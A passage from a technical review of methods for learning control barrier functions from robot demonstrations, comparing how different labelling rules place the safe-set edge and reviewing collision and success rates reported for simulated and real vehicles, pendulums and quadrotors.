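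An ambiguous state is labeled safe if some action leads from it to a next state that resembles the training data and has a positive value under the barrier function learned so far. Otherwise it is labeled unsafe. Without the resemblance requirement, a state could be labeled safe only because the barrier function happens to be positive in a region with no training data, where its value is arbitrary.

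To test for resemblance, the method trains two classifiers on the labelled states, one lenient and one strict. A state counts as familiar and safe only if it scores above 0.1 on the lenient classifier and above 0.9 on the strict one. A third network proposes the action that leads to the highest barrier value among familiar states, so the method needs to check only that action.

The labelling rule justifies its safe labels better than its unsafe ones. If the learned safe set is control-invariant, a state with an action leading into it is safe. But a state with no such action may also be safe, because the learned set may be too small or the next state may just be unfamiliar. Labelling that state unsafe relies on the same assumption as the shell, that unfamiliar states are unsafe. The labels also depend on a function that is still being trained, so Yu and colleagues start using them only after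 a tenth of the training is over.

Yu and colleagues drove a wheeled robot around pedestrians by hand for 40 minutes, about 15 of them in successful runs and 25 in failed ones. In 30 real test runs, the resulting filter succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent for a standard learned barrier function. A conventional navigation program reached 86.7 percent, only two fewer successes than the filter. The comparison with the standard method does not isolate the effect of the labelling rule, because they also changed the derivative term to use the third network's actions instead of the recorded ones.

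The method makes good use of a few known failures, but it requires them. Without them, a constant score above 0.9 would satisfy both classifiers, and every state would count as familiar.

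## Whether the controls can keep the system inside the learned set

A learned safe set must exclude every failure state, and from every state in it the machine must have an action that keeps it inside. A label based on distance to the data can help with the first requirement, but the second depends on the machine's brakes, steering and momentum. Only the derivative condition includes these dynamics in the training loss.

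### A collision that has become unavoidable

In the garage, the action was the car's speed, so the car could stop anywhere. Now suppose the car has momentum. Its state is the distance $d$ to a wall and the speed $v$ towards it, and the action is the braking $a$, up to 5 m/s². Stopping takes $v^2/10$ metres, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s.

In one demonstration, the car is 12 metres from the wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s, and the driver can stop with 2 metres to spare. A ball of radius 3 around this state includes the state 9 metres from the wall at the same speed. No collision has happened there, so it belongs to the geometric safe set $S$, and the ball meets the requirement that $D$ lie inside $S$. But even under full braking, a car in that state hits the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 3 m/s.

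The ball could have a radius of almost 12 without touching the wall, but to exclude every state from which a collision is unavoidable, its radius must be below about 0.87 (counting a metre and a metre per second as equal). This smaller limit depends on the brakes, so it can't be determined from the recorded positions.

The derivative condition can rule out a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Suppose $h$ is positive when the car is 9 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, and negative at the wall. If every state with $h \ge 0$ had an action satisfying the condition, the car could stay among those states forever. But the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does, so the condition must fail somewhere on the way.

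The function $h = d - 9$ follows the edge of the ball. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't depend on the braking. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens whenever the action affects $h$ only through a higher derivative. At the recorded state, $h$ is 3 and falls at 10 per second. With $\alpha(r) = r$, the condition allows a fall of only 3 per second, so training penalises this function.

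A function that includes the speed does better, such as $h = d - v^2/10$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is $-v + va/5$, so at 10 m/s the condition becomes $a \ge (10-h)/2$.

| Distance at 10 m/s (m) | $h$ | Braking required (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | −1 | 5.5 (not available) |

Training can still miss the problem if it checks the condition in too few places. With $\alpha(r) = 4r$, the bad function $h = d - 9$ passes at the recorded state, because the condition now allows a fall of 12 per second. It fails only within 11.5 metres of the wall, where there may be no recordings. The slope limit on $q_i$ would prevent this, but with a derivative margin of 0.01 and a radius of 3, it would let $q_i$ change by only 0.0033 per unit of distance.

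### Checking the condition with the demonstrator's actions

Searching for the best available action at every state throughout training can be slow, so Robey and colleagues check the derivative condition using the action recorded in the demonstration. Passing this check is enough to show that the condition holds at that state, but a valid barrier function can fail it if only a different action satisfies the condition.

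Suppose the driver at 12 metres brakes at only 3 m/s², which is safe for about another half second. Then $h = d - v^2/10$ falls by 4 per second, but with $\alpha(r) = r$ the condition allows it to fall by only 2. Training therefore penalises the function, even though it is valid and full braking would hold $h$ steady. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that using recorded actions may be conservative for this reason.

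In 2020 Lindemann and colleagues pointed out that the best action often has a simple formula. If the car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², the highest rate of change of $h$ is

$$-v\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial d} + 5\left|\frac{\partial h}{\partial v}\right| .$$

This formula uses no recorded actions, so labelling the edges would need only the demonstrated states. However, the formula relies on the model's prediction for an action the demonstrator may never have tried. Lindemann and colleagues' later version, which allows for errors in the model and the measurements, gives the formula only for the case where both are exact. They also argue that recorded actions remain useful as evidence that a safe action exists.

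### Demonstrating recovery

If training uses recorded actions, the demonstrations must include actions that move the system away from the edge of the learned safe set. At that edge $h$ is zero, so with a derivative margin of 0.01 the recorded action must raise $h$ by at least 0.01 per second. Demonstrations of calm driving in the middle of the lane don't include examples of this.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor at 1 m/s, and its action is the direction it drives in. If the demonstrator drives parallel to the edge of the safe set, $h$ stays constant and the condition fails, however steep $h$ is. If the demonstrator heads inwards at 1 degree, $h$ must rise by at least 0.57 per metre from the edge, but at 10 degrees 0.06 per metre is enough.

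A barrier function can therefore be smoother if the recorded motion points more directly away from the unsafe set. For this reason, Robey and colleagues recommend demonstrations that move away from that set, like the short runs in their planar experiment. They add that stronger controls make this easier.

The demonstrator has to reach the edge before showing how to return from it. If the recording includes the outward drift, the derivative term also has to accommodate actions that lower $h$ near the edge. To avoid this, the demonstrator could steer to the side of the lane with the recorder off, then switch it on and steer back.

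Recovery runs also start closer to danger than ordinary driving does, so they extend the demonstrated region. If a run starts where recovery is only just possible, even a small ball around that state includes states from which recovery is impossible. The radius $\epsilon$ may therefore have to be smallest around the recovery runs.

### Where recordings begin and end

The shell covers every edge of the data, including edges that the demonstrators drove across. Suppose the recordings cover 100 metres of road at a steady 10 m/s and end while the car is still moving. The shell labels the road just past the 100 metres as unsafe.

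With $\alpha(r) = r$, the derivative condition allows a positive $h$ to shrink but never reach zero. The recorded motion leads into the shell, where $h$ must be negative, so no function that is positive earlier in the run can satisfy both requirements. The buffer doesn't remove this conflict, because the derivative term still includes the buffer's recorded actions.

If training used the best available action, the car could stay within the recorded stretch by braking. The learned safe set would then contain the states from which the car can stop before the end of that stretch, and the filter would stop every car there even though the road ahead is open.

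A system that can't stop may have no way to stay inside the demonstrated region. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai tested the relabelling method on a simulated car that had to pass an obstacle on the way to a goal at a fixed speed. Such a car can stay in a bounded region forever only by driving in loops, and the demonstrations presumably contained no loops. If so, the demonstrated region contains no control-invariant set, and no valid barrier function exists there. With the learned filter, the car collided in 69.3 percent of runs.

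With the same method, a robot that could stop anywhere had no collisions but rarely reached its goal. The two tests also differ in other ways, so they can't show how many of the car's collisions happened because it couldn't stop.

The two simulated aircraft couldn't stop either, and Robey and colleagues ended each automatic flight once the aircraft were far apart. A shell of unsafe examples at those large separations would have contradicted the recorded motion, but the safe labels they added there prevented the conflict.

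The start of a recording causes less trouble because the motion there leads into the data, so $h$ can rise from negative to positive without violating the derivative condition. But the first recorded states may lose their safe labels, and the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that starts outside the learned safe set. Starting the recording a little before the point where the filter will take over would help.

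The best place to end a recording is a state where the machine can remain, such as a parking space. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses this idea when it defines a state as safe if some controller can drive the system from it into a target set without violating a constraint.

Even then, the final state may lie on the edge of the data. In Yang and Sibai's inverted-pendulum test, the relabelling method marked states near the goal as unsafe. Each recording stopped once the pendulum's state came within 0.1 of the goal, which probably left too few recorded states around it. Continuing to record while the pendulum settled would have filled this gap.

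### Jumping over the shell

A digital filter reads the state every $T$ seconds and holds its action fixed in between, so a fast machine can cross a thin shell between two readings and reach the unlabelled states beyond it. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, use a simple bound on this movement. If the state changes at a speed of at most $M$, it moves no further than $MT$ between readings. Getting from $D$ to the far side of the shell takes a move of more than $\sigma$, so

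$$\sigma \ge MT$$

guarantees at least one reading inside the shell.

$M$ measures how fast the whole state changes, not only the position. For a car at 10 m/s under full braking, the distance changes by 10 and the speed by 5 each second, so $M = \sqrt{10^2+5^2}$, or about 11.2. With ten readings a second, the shell must be at least 1.12 wide. A shell 0.2 wide needs 56 readings a second.

A reading inside the shell reveals that the car has left the learned safe set, but the car may already be unable to return. Training doesn't enforce the derivative condition there. It's better to prevent the car from leaving, and Breeden and colleagues point out that meeting the condition only at the readings does not ensure this. They tighten it to

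$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) + \ell M T ,$$

where $\ell$ limits how fast the terms of the condition change with the state.

In the garage, with $h = x - 2$ and $\alpha(r) = r$, $\ell$ is 1. A top speed of 4 m/s and ten readings a second make the extra term 0.4, so the car stops 2.4 metres from the wall instead of 2. The extra 40 centimetres are unnecessary, because even without the extra term, the car covers at most a tenth of its remaining distance to the line between one reading and the next, so it never crosses. Breeden and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the second derivative of $h$ between readings. In the garage this derivative is zero, so the bound adds no extra distance.

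Another option is to tolerate a small overshoot. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the machine stays inside a slightly larger set if the error from holding the action is small enough. For edge labelling, the larger set should lie inside $D$, where training enforces the derivative condition.

Tan and colleagues use the predicted value of $h$ at the next reading instead of its rate of change. If that value is at least $L_h M T$, $h$ cannot be negative at any time between the current reading and the next. Braking affects this prediction even when $h$ depends only on distance. But in a tenth of a second, full braking changes the car's position by only 2.5 centimetres, while the car covers almost a metre. A one-step prediction therefore doesn't make a distance-only function valid for a car that needs 10 metres to stop.

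### What an ideal inferred constraint contains

These conflicts would largely disappear if the unsafe labels covered exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states would form the largest control-invariant set that excludes failure. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint inference recovers this unsafe set under ideal conditions. "Backward reachable tube" is their name for it. (The racing paper uses the same term for the states that can safely reach a target, which is almost the opposite.)

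The proof starts with two drivers who have the same goals. One avoids only the wall, while the other also avoids every state from which hitting the wall is inevitable. Their best routes are the same, because the first driver can't enter such a state without hitting the wall later. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations whether a driver is avoiding only the failure set (the wall) or the larger set that also includes those states.

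The next step compares the demonstrator with a learner that ignores the constraint. Let $\rho_L(x)$ and $\rho_D(x)$ measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit a state. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

$$\hat c(x) = \log\frac{\rho_L(x)}{\rho_D(x)} ,$$

which is infinite where the learner goes and the demonstrator never does. To make this region match the backward reachable tube, the learner must visit every state and the demonstrator must visit every state outside the tube. Both do so if they are maximum-entropy controllers, which prefer rewarding actions but give every permitted action some chance. One round of constraint inference is then enough.

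People don't drive this way. Qadri and colleagues therefore extend the result to many tasks with the same dynamics and constraint, so that the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states collectively. If they miss some, a perfect classifier still marks every state in the tube as unsafe, but it also marks safe states that no demonstrator visited as unsafe.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, using demonstrations of about 200 tasks. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. The inferred sets resembled the tubes that a conventional solver computed, and the less agile car had the larger one. The researchers attribute the errors in the inferred sets to limited coverage. For a very agile machine, the tube is almost identical to the failure set. They suggest this is why constraint inference seemed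 to find the obstacles themselves in earlier experiments, which often used agile machines.

The tube depends on the demonstrator's machine, so the labels may be wrong for a different one. At 10 m/s, demonstrations from the car that brakes at 5 m/s² ideally lead to an unsafe label for everything within 10 metres of the wall. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 5 metres, so it loses 5 metres of usable road. A car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres but would still get a safe label at 15 metres.

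Qadri and colleagues show that a planner can handle the weaker car by avoiding the inferred set and looking ahead with the car's own dynamics. The result is safe but may be too cautious, although in this example the planner finds the correct distance of 20 metres.

A barrier function trained directly on the labels has no such protection. At 15 metres, the safe label conflicts with the derivative condition for the weaker car. Recorded actions can hide this conflict because they include braking at up to 5 m/s², which is harder than the weaker car can brake. The designer therefore has to exclude actions beyond the weaker car's limits, or use those limits in the formula for the best action.

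For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations on several machines and keeping only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. With the cars that brake at 5 and 10 m/s², the forbidden distance at 10 m/s would shrink to 5 metres. Adding a car with stronger brakes would shrink it further.

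## How the choices compare in size and correctness

The location of the learned safe set's edge depends on the labelling rule, even when the demonstrations are identical. A hand calculation on a toy problem, not taken from any of the papers, gives an idea of how much the location varies.

### Every rule on one line

A point moves along a line, and a wall fills the line from 1.0 to its right-hand end at 1.2. The point can stop instantly, so every position below 1.0 is safe. The demonstrations visit 15 positions equally often, from 0 to 0.70 in steps of 0.05. The calculation puts each edge as far right as the labels allow, just short of the first position labelled unsafe. Real training, with its margins and buffer, could put each edge further left.

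**Shell.** Balls of radius 0.1 reach 0.80 and leave out the last 0.20 of the safe line. Balls of radius 0.4 reach 1.10 and include 0.10 of the wall. Any radius above 0.025 closes the gaps between the recordings, so the data fit both radii equally well.

**Relabelling.** If only the outermost position at each end becomes unsafe, the edge is at 0.70. Relabelling 40 percent of the positions, the share Lindemann and colleagues used in their driving test, makes three at each end unsafe and moves the edge to 0.60.

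**Simulated steps.** Suppose each demonstrated position produces one unlikely step of 0.1 in each direction. The step from 0.65 lands on 0.75, where no demonstration went, so the edge is at 0.75. But the positions from 0.10 to 0.60 each get two unsafe labels and one safe one. The loss averages the 30 unsafe examples and the 15 safe ones separately, so the unsafe and safe terms are equal at those positions. If the unsafe term has a weight of 1.2, it outweighs the safe term, and the set loses another 0.50 of safe line from its middle.

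A longer step reduces this overlap, as it did in the garage, but it is dangerous with sparse data. If 0.70 were the only recorded position, a step of 0.4 would put the first unsafe label to its right at 1.10, inside the wall.

**Passed-up route.** A wall on a line leaves no way around it, so suppose the goal is at 1.2, the demonstrators stop at 0.70, and the reference controller drives straight on. Only the controller visits 0.75 and beyond, so those positions are labeled unsafe. Under the stricter logic of Chou and colleagues, the edge is in the same place and is certain. A route ending at 0.75 gets closer to the goal and contains only one new position, so by that logic the position must be unsafe. But 0.75 is safe, and the demonstrators stopped before it out of caution. If the goal were at 0.70, the controller would stop there too, no position would be labeled unsafe, and the set could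 run to the end of the line.

**One-class threshold.** A threshold that drops the sparsest 10 percent of evenly spread data removes 5 percent from each end. On the right, this is a width of 0.035, which puts the edge at 0.665.

| Rule | Setting | Edge | False unsafe length | Missed unsafe length | What moves the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | radius 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | the radius |
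| Shell | radius 0.4 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.10 | the radius |
| Relabelling | one position per end | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | the number relabelled |
| Relabelling | 40 percent | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | the number relabelled |
| Simulated steps | 0.1 each way | 0.75 | 0.25 (0.75 without the middle) | 0 | the spacing of the data |
| Passed-up route | goal at 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | how far the demonstrators went |
| Passed-up route | goal at 0.70 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.20 | the goal |
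| One-class | drops 10 percent | 0.665 | 0.335 | 0 | the share dropped |

The wall's position does not appear in any of these calculations. Let $r$ be how far the edge lies past the last demonstrated position, and $c$ the distance from that position to the wall, here 0.30. The right-hand errors are then

$$\text{false unsafe} = \max(0,\, c-r), \qquad \text{missed unsafe} = \max(0,\, r-c).$$

The designer's settings determine $r$, but $c$ is unknown if the demonstrations are the only evidence. The shell with radius 0.1 looks best in the table because the demonstrators kept well away from the wall. If the wall began at 0.72, that shell would let the point go 0.08 into the wall, and the two rules with an edge at 0.75 would let it go 0.03 in. Only relabelling and the one-class threshold would keep the point out of the wall.

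### The four-system test

In October 2025 Yang and Sibai compared their constraint-based labels with relabelling and with the in-distribution method of Castañeda and colleagues. They also trained a barrier function on the same simulated states that their method used, but with the correct labels. The difference between these two results shows how much performance is lost by having to infer the labels.

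The four simulated systems were:

- **Single integrator.** A point in the plane whose velocity the controller sets. It starts at least 3 units from the centre of a round obstacle and heads for a goal on the opposite side.
- **Inverted pendulum.** The controller has to bring it upright while its angle and speed stay inside a small rectangle.
- **Car.** It drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. A square obstacle lies between its start and its goal.
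- **Quadrotor.** A flat model with six state variables. It starts 2 units above the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees, and has to right itself and fly to a goal without touching the ground.

Yang and Sibai recorded 150 demonstrations for the single integrator, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadrotor. All figures below are percentages of test runs.

| System | Collisions: relabelling | Collisions: constraint labels | Collisions: true labels | Success: relabelling | Success: constraint labels | Success: true labels |
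|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 | 17.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

The in-distribution method did worse than the constraint labels on all four systems. On the pendulum it collided in 2.8 percent of runs and succeeded in the other 97.2 percent. On the quadrotor it collided in 65.7 percent and succeeded in 2.8 percent.

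With relabelling, the single integrator avoided a collision but didn't reach the goal in about 90 percent of runs. Even with true labels, this happened in 13.8 percent of runs, probably because the start and goal lie on opposite sides of the obstacle. A point heading almost straight at the middle of an obstacle makes little progress when the filter removes the forward part of its motion.

All the methods kept at least 95 percent of pendulum runs safe, so this task hardly distinguishes them. But Yang and Sibai also plotted runs from states where the reference controller alone would have failed. In those runs, the filters from relabelling and from the in-distribution method let the pendulum enter the failure set on its way to the goal, so the high overall scores seem to come mostly from easy starting states.

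The relabelling figures have a spread of ±25 percentage points for the quadrotor and ±23 for the car. The gaps between these figures and those for the constraint labels are large enough to remain clear despite that spread. I would still not read them as a general ranking of the rules, because of how the test was set up.

Yang and Sibai tested their own method, which had information that the rival methods lacked. It trained on simulated runs of the same reference controller used in the test, while the rivals trained on demonstrations and had to correct a controller whose behaviour was not in their training data. Both rivals also depend on settings that need tuning (the neighbour count and the probability threshold), so poor choices could account for part of the gap. All four systems are small, with two to six state variables, which puts the in-distribution method at a particular disadvantage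 because its labels overlap.

### Which labels were wrong

Yang and Sibai judged the labels by looking at plots and did not count errors. For the pendulum, the in-distribution method put unsafe labels among the demonstrated states. Relabelling avoided that overlap but marked states near the goal as unsafe. The constraint labels came closest to the true labels. They were correct for most states inside the failure set and most states that lead to it.

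The plots for the single integrator show a different mix of errors. Relabelling outlined the obstacle well but excluded part of the area that the demonstrators had crossed, which fits its success rate of 9.8 percent. The constraint labels also marked the obstacle correctly, but they excluded safe ground far from it because the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle. Excluding that ground had little effect on the test runs, which did not need to cross it.

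Yang and Sibai tested different values of the threshold $\delta$ on the single integrator and the car. A value of 0.6 worked consistently well, but a bad choice could ruin the filter.

The line example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference controller always drives to 1.2, but only one demonstration in ten continues past 0.50. With equal numbers of runs, the score between 0.55 and 0.70 is $(10-1)/(10+1)$, or about 0.82. These positions count as unsafe at $\delta = 0.6$, so the edge falls to 0.55, but they count as safe at $\delta = 0.9$, and the edge returns to 0.75.

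### What true unsafe labels add

Using true labels instead of constraint labels changed the collision rate by at most 1.5 percentage points on the first three systems. On the quadrotor, it cut the collision rate from 17.1 to 1.5 percent and raised the success rate by 20.8 percentage points.

The labels account for only part of that gap. Without the shortcut of searching a grid of actions until the last training round, the quadrotor's collision rate was 9.3 percent and its success rate was 87.6 percent, but training took about 25 percent longer. The shortcut therefore accounts for half of the 15.6-point difference in collision rates.

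Using the learned constraint directly as a filter, with no barrier function, made almost no difference for the single integrator, which can stop anywhere. With this filter, the quadrotor collided in 32.1 percent of runs using a coarse grid of actions and 24.2 percent using a fine one, and the fine grid took about seven times as long to run as the barrier function. For the quadrotor, which has momentum, fitting a barrier function to the imperfect labels worked better than applying the labels directly at each step.

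The collision rate also depends on which states are labelled. Labelling the runs from all earlier training rounds, instead of fresh runs of the reference controller, raised the single integrator's collision rate from 0 to 2.2 percent.

Tabbara and Sibai found a much larger benefit from true labels in two-dimensional navigation. Their filter with true labels had no collisions and an average success rate of 93.5 percent across three reference controllers. The in-distribution filter had an average collision rate of 34.5 percent and an average success rate of 5.8 percent. Its collision rate depended almost entirely on the controller, ranging from zero with one that imitates safe runs to 100 percent with one that heads for the goal.

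With camera images, the advantage largely disappeared. For the two imitation controllers, the in-distribution filter collided in 12 percent of runs on average and the true-label filter in 11 percent, but the in-distribution filter reached the goal in 97 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for the true-label filter. Each figure comes from only 50 runs per controller. With the goal-seeking controller, however, the in-distribution filter collided in 80 percent of runs and the true-label filter in 20 percent.

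Even a filter trained on true labels can do worse than no filter. On the simulated swimming robot, where the speed limit gives every recorded state a correct label, such a filter raised the average cost. Correct labels on the recorded states do not make $h$ reliable in the states the filter steers the robot into.

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, measured how much of a correctly labelled safe region a barrier function retains after training. They labelled a state unsafe if a simulated vehicle braking from that state still hit the obstacle. For a vehicle whose acceleration the controller sets directly, these labels recovered 99.28 percent of the largest possible safe set. Yet the barrier function trained on them included only 71 percent of the fast starting states from which braking would have prevented a collision. The figure was 47 percent for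 both a planar aircraft and a quadrotor.

### What a collision rate leaves out

A filter can prevent every collision by never letting the robot move, and the in-distribution filter in Tabbara and Sibai's navigation test came close to doing this. With the controller that imitates safe runs, it cut the collision rate from 6.4 percent to zero but also cut the success rate from 93.6 to 7.8 percent.

Success rates reveal this problem only if the test visits states that the filter wrongly excludes. Bhave and Khound compared their learned barrier function with hand-designed ones, first from rest and then from 288 fast starts. For the directly accelerated vehicle, the fast starts were 0.6 to 2.5 metres from an obstacle, with the vehicle moving towards it at 1.5 to 3.5 m/s. The researchers recorded whether each fast start lay inside the learned or designed safe set, and whether braking alone could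 have prevented a collision.

| Vehicle and barrier function | Collisions from rest (of 288) | Fast starts inside the set | Collisions from those | All collisions from fast starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct acceleration, learned | 0 | 187 | 0 | 47 |
| Direct acceleration, designed, gain 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Direct acceleration, designed, gain 4 | 0 | 205 | 0 | 24 |
| Planar aircraft, learned | 0 | 70 | 0 | 126 |
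| Planar aircraft, designed, gain 4 | 3 | 235 | 84 | 133 |

In runs that started from rest, the first three rows look equally safe, and all three vehicles reached the goal about 98 percent of the time. But the designed set with a gain of 0.5 contained none of the fast starts, and 101 of those starts ended in a collision. Braking could have prevented 76 of these collisions.

The designed function starts from $h_0 = \rho^2 - R^2$, where $\rho$ is the distance to the obstacle's centre and $R$ its radius plus a margin of 0.4 metres. A state is in the set if $h_0$ and

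$$\psi = \dot h_0 + \alpha_1 h_0$$

are both at least zero, where $\alpha_1$ is the gain. Take an obstacle of radius 1 metre and a vehicle 2 metres from its centre, driving straight at it. Here $h_0 = 2.04$ and $\dot h_0 = -4v$, so the set includes speeds up to 0.26 m/s at a gain of 0.5 and up to 2.04 m/s at a gain of 4.

If the vehicle starts there at 2 m/s, $\psi$ is about −7 at the low gain, so the vehicle is outside the set. The filter's condition, $\dot\psi \ge -0.6\,\psi$, requires only that $\psi$ recover gradually. This takes about 0.05 m/s² of braking, although the vehicle needs 2 m/s² to stop before the obstacle. At the same speed and 1.6 metres from the centre, the condition requires no braking. Bhave and Khound's controller also had backup checks, so this calculation covers only part of its behaviour, but it shows that a very cautious set can offer little protection to a vehicle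 that starts outside it.

The planar aircraft with a gain of 4 has the opposite fault. Its set is the largest in the table, but 84 of the 235 fast starts it contains ended in collisions.

Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. In that case, Tayal and colleagues let their filter violate it, with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The filter therefore always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe. If the point on the line had to keep moving right at a fixed speed, every edge in the first table would fail, and moving the edge further left would only make it fail sooner. The car in Yang and Sibai's test may have had the same problem, since it couldn't stop either.

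### Comparisons by other groups

Tayal and colleagues work separately from Yang and Sibai, but they were also testing their own method. In their test with a car and a round obstacle, the method of Robey and colleagues kept 92.48 percent of runs safe, and the in-distribution and conservative methods came within about one percentage point of that. By contrast, relabelling had a 69.3 percent collision rate in Yang and Sibai's test, where the car also moved at a fixed speed. The data are a likely reason for the difference. Tayal and colleagues used random driving from all over the area, including collisions, while Yang and Sibai's demonstrations all led from one small region to one goal.

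The "safe set volume" reported for the same test is the share of starting states from which the controlled car stayed safe in simulation, not the size of the learned safe set. It is 81.92 percent for the method of Robey and colleagues, 83.32 for the in-distribution method, 90.94 for the conservative one and 92.57 for Tayal and colleagues' own. It is 42.51 percent for the controller without a filter, which has no barrier function. A state that $h$ wrongly marks as unsafe can still count towards the volume if the car happens to stay safe from there.

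The car's limited turning ability puts a ceiling on these numbers. It moves at 0.6 units per second and turns at up to 1 radian per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.6. If it drives straight at the centre of the obstacle, which has a radius of 0.2, it has to start turning at least 0.53 units from that centre. Across the 2-by-2 area, a collision is unavoidable from about 5 percent of states, so a perfect filter would score about 95 percent. The method of Robey and colleagues let the car collide in about 13 percent of states from which a collision was avoidable.

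For the simulated walking and swimming robots, Tayal and colleagues describe the in-distribution method's boundaries as often too restrictive, at the expense of the task, while Tabbara and Sibai found the method too permissive. In Tabbara and Sibai's tests, it had the highest average reward and the highest cost of the filters compared on both robots. Both groups used robots from the same benchmark and the same collection of recorded data. The difference may come from the probability threshold, which determines how many simulated actions produce unsafe labels.

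The method that treats all of a learner's runs as unsafe has not yet been compared with other ways of generating labels. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* only compares imitation methods with and without a barrier function. Its trials on a real car show why distance from obstacles is a poor measure of quality. The version that almost never reached the goal kept an average minimum distance of 0.50 metres, compared with 0.19 metres for the version that usually reached it.
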